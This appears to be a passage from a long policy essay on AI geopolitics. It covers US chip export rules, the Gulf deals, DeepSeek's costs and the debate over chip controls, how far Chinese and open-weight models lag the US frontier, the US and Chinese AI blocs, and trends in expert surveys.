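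Trump was in the Gulf that week making deals. TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025) summarised the terms as chips in return for security concessions and matching investment in the United States. Nvidia announced that Humain, a new Saudi state company, would start with 18,000 GB300 chips. That order was larger than the basic quota for a whole country. The UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

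Weeks earlier, CNAS (2025) had recommended keeping limits on the UAE and Saudi Arabia in particular, which it considered able to overtake the United States. Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, said it was unclear whether the deals' security conditions bound governments or only companies, and whether Huawei equipment could be installed in the same data centres as American chips.

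The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect even though nobody was enforcing it. BIS had sent a replacement for White House review that February and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

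On 19 November 2026 a new rule removed most of the old one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the present position:

- The national quotas and the controls on model weights are gone.
- Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million points, or about 760 H100s.
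- The earlier licence requirements for a list of countries apply again.
- Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.

BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, which is much the same reason Biden's officials had given. The exemption for American companies also resembles the Biden plan to let trusted cloud providers control access abroad. The new rule spares Poland and the other European allies that the old one had offended, but four of the five newly named countries were among those CSIS had expected the old quotas to hurt. Even towards China the policy has been mixed, since conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allow licensed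 sales of some advanced chips there, up to half the volume sold in the United States.

### Bargaining power and dependence

The Gulf states had capital, energy and the option of moving closer to China, and they got more chips than Biden's basic quotas would have given them. Malaysia had less success. It was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre capacity by 2026, but had leased much of that capacity to Chinese companies such as ByteDance, and it now faces a licence requirement.

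Even the successful governments were bargaining for American products. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and about half of all the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed American partner. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that American companies' sovereignty products often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies they consider such an order possible.

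In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off access to AI models. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the government directed the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, though it later lifted the restrictions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the episode a reminder of how much the world depends on "the whims of the U.S. government".

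Owning a data centre would not have helped anyone who relied on Mythos, because Anthropic controlled the model. A country running an open-weight model on its own machines could have carried on, but with a weaker system. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". They think its size and the speed of progress at the frontier should guide middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight.

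Combining the speed of progress with the size of the gap gives four scenarios, named Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is wide, so the United States is able to ration access to its best systems and has a reason to. The authors think a middle power's best protection there may be to control something the frontier companies need, as Taiwan does with chip manufacturing. They consider such control useful in almost every future.

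The Diffusion Rule offers some support for that advice, since its top group included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all have key roles in the supply of chips. But most of the group were close allies anyway, and the order of June 2026 made no exception for countries with bargaining power. Few countries could gain it quickly, since Taiwan, for example, has been investing in semiconductors for more than forty years.

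Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts more hope in cooperation. It argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful technological agency together, although none can match the United States or China alone. As a group they would have more to offer, since one might contribute energy and another engineers or chipmaking equipment. So far they have mostly acted separately. G42 negotiated for itself, Saudi Arabia and the UAE made their own deals with Trump, and 40 per cent of the countries in the CNAS index are backing a single project.

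## January 2025 and after: What DeepSeek changed in the argument

The chip quotas and most of the national AI programmes were based on the assumption that advanced AI takes many expensive chips. A week after Washington announced the quotas, DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far fewer. Some commentators concluded that China had caught up. Others concluded that smaller countries and companies could now build advanced AI too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought chips mattered more than ever.

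### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model pretrained mostly on enormous amounts of text. In January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. This second stage rewards a model for solving problems, such as those in mathematics or programming, after writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had already done this with o1, released in preview in September 2024.

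R1 got most of the attention, but V3 was the bigger technical achievement. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei credited V3's engineers with real innovations in efficiency. For instance, they had gone further than anyone before with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. That figure covers only the training of that one model and leaves out hardware, staff and earlier experiments, as Huw Roberts pointed out in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute. According to New America's *DeepSeek’s Disruption* (2025), the company said it had used 2,000 chips, while Meta's latest model had needed 16,000. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion,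 though Amodei warned that nobody outside the company could be certain of that number. If it is right, DeepSeek trained V3 on 4 per cent of its chips, and the advertised cost was less than 1 per cent of the value of its hardware.

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, a loss of $589 billion according to Qi's *DeepSeek* (2025). American technology stocks as a whole lost about $1 trillion in a day. Roberts thought investors had realised that competitive models needed less computing power than they had assumed and that Chinese competition was tougher, though only the first is obviously bad for a company that sells chips.

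### The "Sputnik moment"

Kai-Fu Lee had once used the phrase "Sputnik moment" for China's shock at AlphaGo, and in January 2025 commentators applied it to the United States. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* argued that R1 matched and sometimes beat o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning, at 2 per cent of the price. Many people had thought American start-ups were two to three years ahead. The article concluded that export controls no longer stifled Chinese AI and that China "might be in the lead".

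The evidence suggested that China had narrowed the American lead but not closed it. R1 appeared about four months after the preview of the model it matched, and matched it only on certain kinds of task. Amodei said that V3 performed close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world programming. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but even by his figures China was only months behind, whereas Toner, Xiao and Ding had written in 2023 that it trailed by years.

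Roberts accepted that the models were impressive but didn't think they were a turning point. DeepSeek had trained them on H800s, slower versions of Nvidia's best chip, which it had obtained before Washington banned their sale to China in October 2023. The controls therefore had little time to work, and DeepSeek's founder called access to chips the company's biggest challenge. Western companies already knew many of the techniques, and they could study DeepSeek's published work and apply the lessons with more computing power.

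Roberts thought a real Sputnik moment would mean that China had overtaken the United States. Chinese companies might do this by making better use of cheap models throughout the economy, with American policymakers realising only slowly that they had backed the wrong approach. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies kept building larger language models. Roberts's view that China already led in practical applications is hard to reconcile with Ding's finding that it was badly placed to spread AI through its economy.

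Later measurements mostly support Roberts on who leads. According to an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The gap seems to have shrunk recently. NDTV reported a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

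Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at about 3 per cent, though China Daily is a state newspaper. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts thought the model could narrow the gap within "weeks".

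A small average gap can hide a large one in a particular skill. Within days of K3's release, British and American government testers measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The testers described their work as preliminary in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers one skill in one month, and newer Chinese models may do much better.

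China is still behind, but it is close enough that few people would now call the United States the only country able to build advanced models.

### Whether cheap models would spread power

The Diplomat also predicted that "more small players and middle powers" would enter the competition by copying the methods DeepSeek had shared. It argued that no laboratory could keep a lasting advantage, so any Chinese lead would be temporary too.

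Qi Dapeng, a professor at the Chinese military's National Defense University, went further in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He thought DeepSeek had broken an American monopoly and would help produce a multipolar world, in which the European Union and poorer countries developed their own AI. He noted that India accounted for 15.6 per cent of downloads in the first 18 days, and that over 100,000 developers downloaded DeepSeek's code during a week of releases in February.

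These figures show who used DeepSeek's work, but not that India or anyone else could build a comparable model. Qi's other evidence is weaker still. He asked Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to forecast the future of AI, and it predicted a bipolar world. He then asked what would happen if China put cooperation with most countries ahead of confronting the United States. The chatbot predicted a shift to a multipolar world, but the question had assumed much of what Qi was trying to prove.

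New America, a Washington think tank, was more cautious. It thought DeepSeek's approach could widen access to advanced AI if others could replicate it, but that efficiency would not solve problems such as a shortage of good data. It also thought DeepSeek's result suggested that governments wanting sovereign AI might get further with good engineers than with the Nvidia chips Jensen Huang had been telling them they needed.

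Open-weight models have since become much better, and the best of them are Chinese. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire judged in July that Kimi K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier and described them as far cheaper to use. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and compared the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

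The size of the lag depends partly on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. That study found the smallest gap around the release of R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, 9.8 months, at V3, released only a month before R1, and the smallest, 2.2 months, at DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026. The two findings about DeepSeek's early models are compatible, because R1's extra training let it match a much newer American model than V3 could. But they don't show whether the gap has narrowed over the long run.

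Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task drops sharply, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable. The newsletter also finds that most users of open models choose from a small number of them.

So far, The Diplomat and Qi have been more accurate about the use of AI than about its development. A government or company almost anywhere can now download a model that would have been at the frontier some months earlier. Smaller developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (the maker of the GLM models), have joined DeepSeek near the frontier, but those two are also Chinese. The national models that other countries trained from scratch remain far behind.

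### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei thought people had misunderstood what V3's training cost meant. AI developers constantly find ways to get the same performance from less computation, and chips improve too. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. By that estimate, people should have expected a cheap model at the end of 2024, and the question was whether V3 cost less than the trend predicted.

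Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier. If training costs fell fourfold each year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 was not as good, and Amodei estimated that the difference was worth another factor of two in training cost, which he thought generous to DeepSeek. Multiplying four by two, he concluded that V3 could have cost about eight times less than the American models and still been on trend.

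Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", which is consistent with that figure but too vague to confirm it. V3 was about five times cheaper than Sonnet if Sonnet cost $30 million, which is slightly worse than the trend, and nearly eleven times cheaper if Sonnet cost $60 million, which is somewhat better.

The result also depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which was a guess. In 2020, Amodei's team had published an estimate of 1.68 times a year. At that rate, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, and DeepSeek would look exceptional. The older estimate is probably too low, because it counted better algorithms but not better hardware. Still, the calculation shows only that V3 was plausibly on trend. Amodei did concede that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

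He also denied that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. A company that can train the same model for a quarter of the price usually spends the old budget on a better model, because a more capable model is worth much more. He therefore found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

### Millions of chips

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, he predicted a bipolar world, in which China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, he predicted a unipolar world, at least for a time, and thought the United States and its allies might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

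Amodei therefore called well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which of these two worlds would come about. He argued that smugglers might hide a trade worth $1 billion, but not one worth $100 billion. DeepSeek's chips were a mixture of H100s, which it could have obtained only illegally, older H800s, and H20s, which the rules still allowed. He took the mixture as evidence that the controls were working, since otherwise the company would have bought only the best chips.

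He has a commercial interest in chip controls, which handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals without costing it any sales. 404 Media objected that he had offered a choice between an American and a Chinese "dystopia" when other futures were possible. A practical objection is that China might steal the finished models, in which case it would need chips to run them but not to train them.

Washington has only partly followed his advice. It now allows licensed sales of some advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The United States had far more AI computing power than China in 2025, though smuggled chips and rented foreign machines make China's total hard to determine. In July 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence still described American laboratories as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese ones as relying on efficiency.

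If China can stay within months of the frontier with so much less computing power, chips may matter less than Amodei thought. But some of its progress may depend on American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce them. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, and Beijing denies it.

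tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's own chips, researchers and data from what it obtains from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. They think the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers rely mostly on distillation, they would slow down too, much as Toner, Xiao and Ding's cyclist would on losing the leader's slipstream. If they rely mostly on their own work, they would catch up. The number of months between the two countries' models can't distinguish these cases, and Amodei's forecast has another year to run.

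### Two blocs, with some countries in both

By the autumn of 2026 both governments were also organising other countries into AI blocs. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Pax Silica, an American-led group aimed at strengthening AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative aimed at shaping global rules for AI. The American side offers the most advanced chips and models, while the Chinese side offers cheaper, open models.

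Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. It has minerals needed for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres, and it has profited from both sides. Its government signed a deal involving Nvidia for a "data center valley" worth up to $10 billion. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat.

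The US State Department said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they substantively take part in initiatives with a competing vision. China presents its own organisation as open to all, and its embassy in Washington said that AI "should not be owned by major countries". Kyle Chan of Brookings attributed the difference to the fact that the United States already has a strong network of allies, while China has to win countries over. This gives what he called "swing countries" some power.

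The blocs resemble the two zones that Lee predicted in 2018. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argued in November that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology develops. Kazakhstan has some say over which country's investment it accepts, but that gives it little influence over the models themselves.

### What foreign-policy experts expected

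The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys foreign-policy experts each year about what the world will look like in ten years. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from late 2023, and *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reported answers from November and December 2024, before DeepSeek's V3 had attracted attention. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) covered late 2025, after DeepSeek's releases.

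| | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 288 | 357 | 447 |
| US citizens among them | 60% | Just under 55% | About half |
| Expect the United States to lead in technological innovation | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| Expect a world largely split into US and Chinese blocs | 44% | 47% | About 90% expect one or the other |
| Expect a multipolar world | 73% | About 75% | (see above) |

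In the last survey, 44 per cent expected China to lead in technology, almost as many as chose the United States. The share choosing the United States fell by 5 points before DeepSeek's releases, which could be chance even if the respondents had been random samples. It fell by 11 points afterwards, which would be hard to explain by chance. The share of Americans among the respondents also fell, but only by about 5 points, so that could explain no more than about 5 points of the later fall, even if every American had chosen the United States and nobody else had.

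The wording is a more serious problem. The earlier surveys asked whether the United States would be "dominant" in technological innovation, while the last asked which power would lead. Engelke notes in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) that some questions differ slightly from year to year. A country can lead without dominating, so the new wording could have raised the American figure. It may have done so for diplomacy, where the American share rose from 24 to 38 per cent. But naming China as an alternative could have lowered the American figure.

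Even if the fall was real, DeepSeek may not have caused it. The share expecting the United States to lead economically also dropped, from 49 to 33 per cent, and Donald Trump returned to office between the two surveys. The technology question covered more than AI. The respondents also came from the Council's own network, and in the last survey about three-quarters were men and a similar share were over 50, so the results describe a particular group of experts, not the public.

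The answers about blocs and a multipolar world concern world politics in general. In the first two surveys, the shares for these answers add up to more than 100 per cent, so some respondents must have expected both, perhaps a world with several powers in which most countries still align with the United States or China. In late 2025, only 7 per cent expected the United States to dominate the world alone, and 4 per cent expected China to. On technology, 91 per cent named one of those two countries as the likely leader, and 5 per cent named the European Union.
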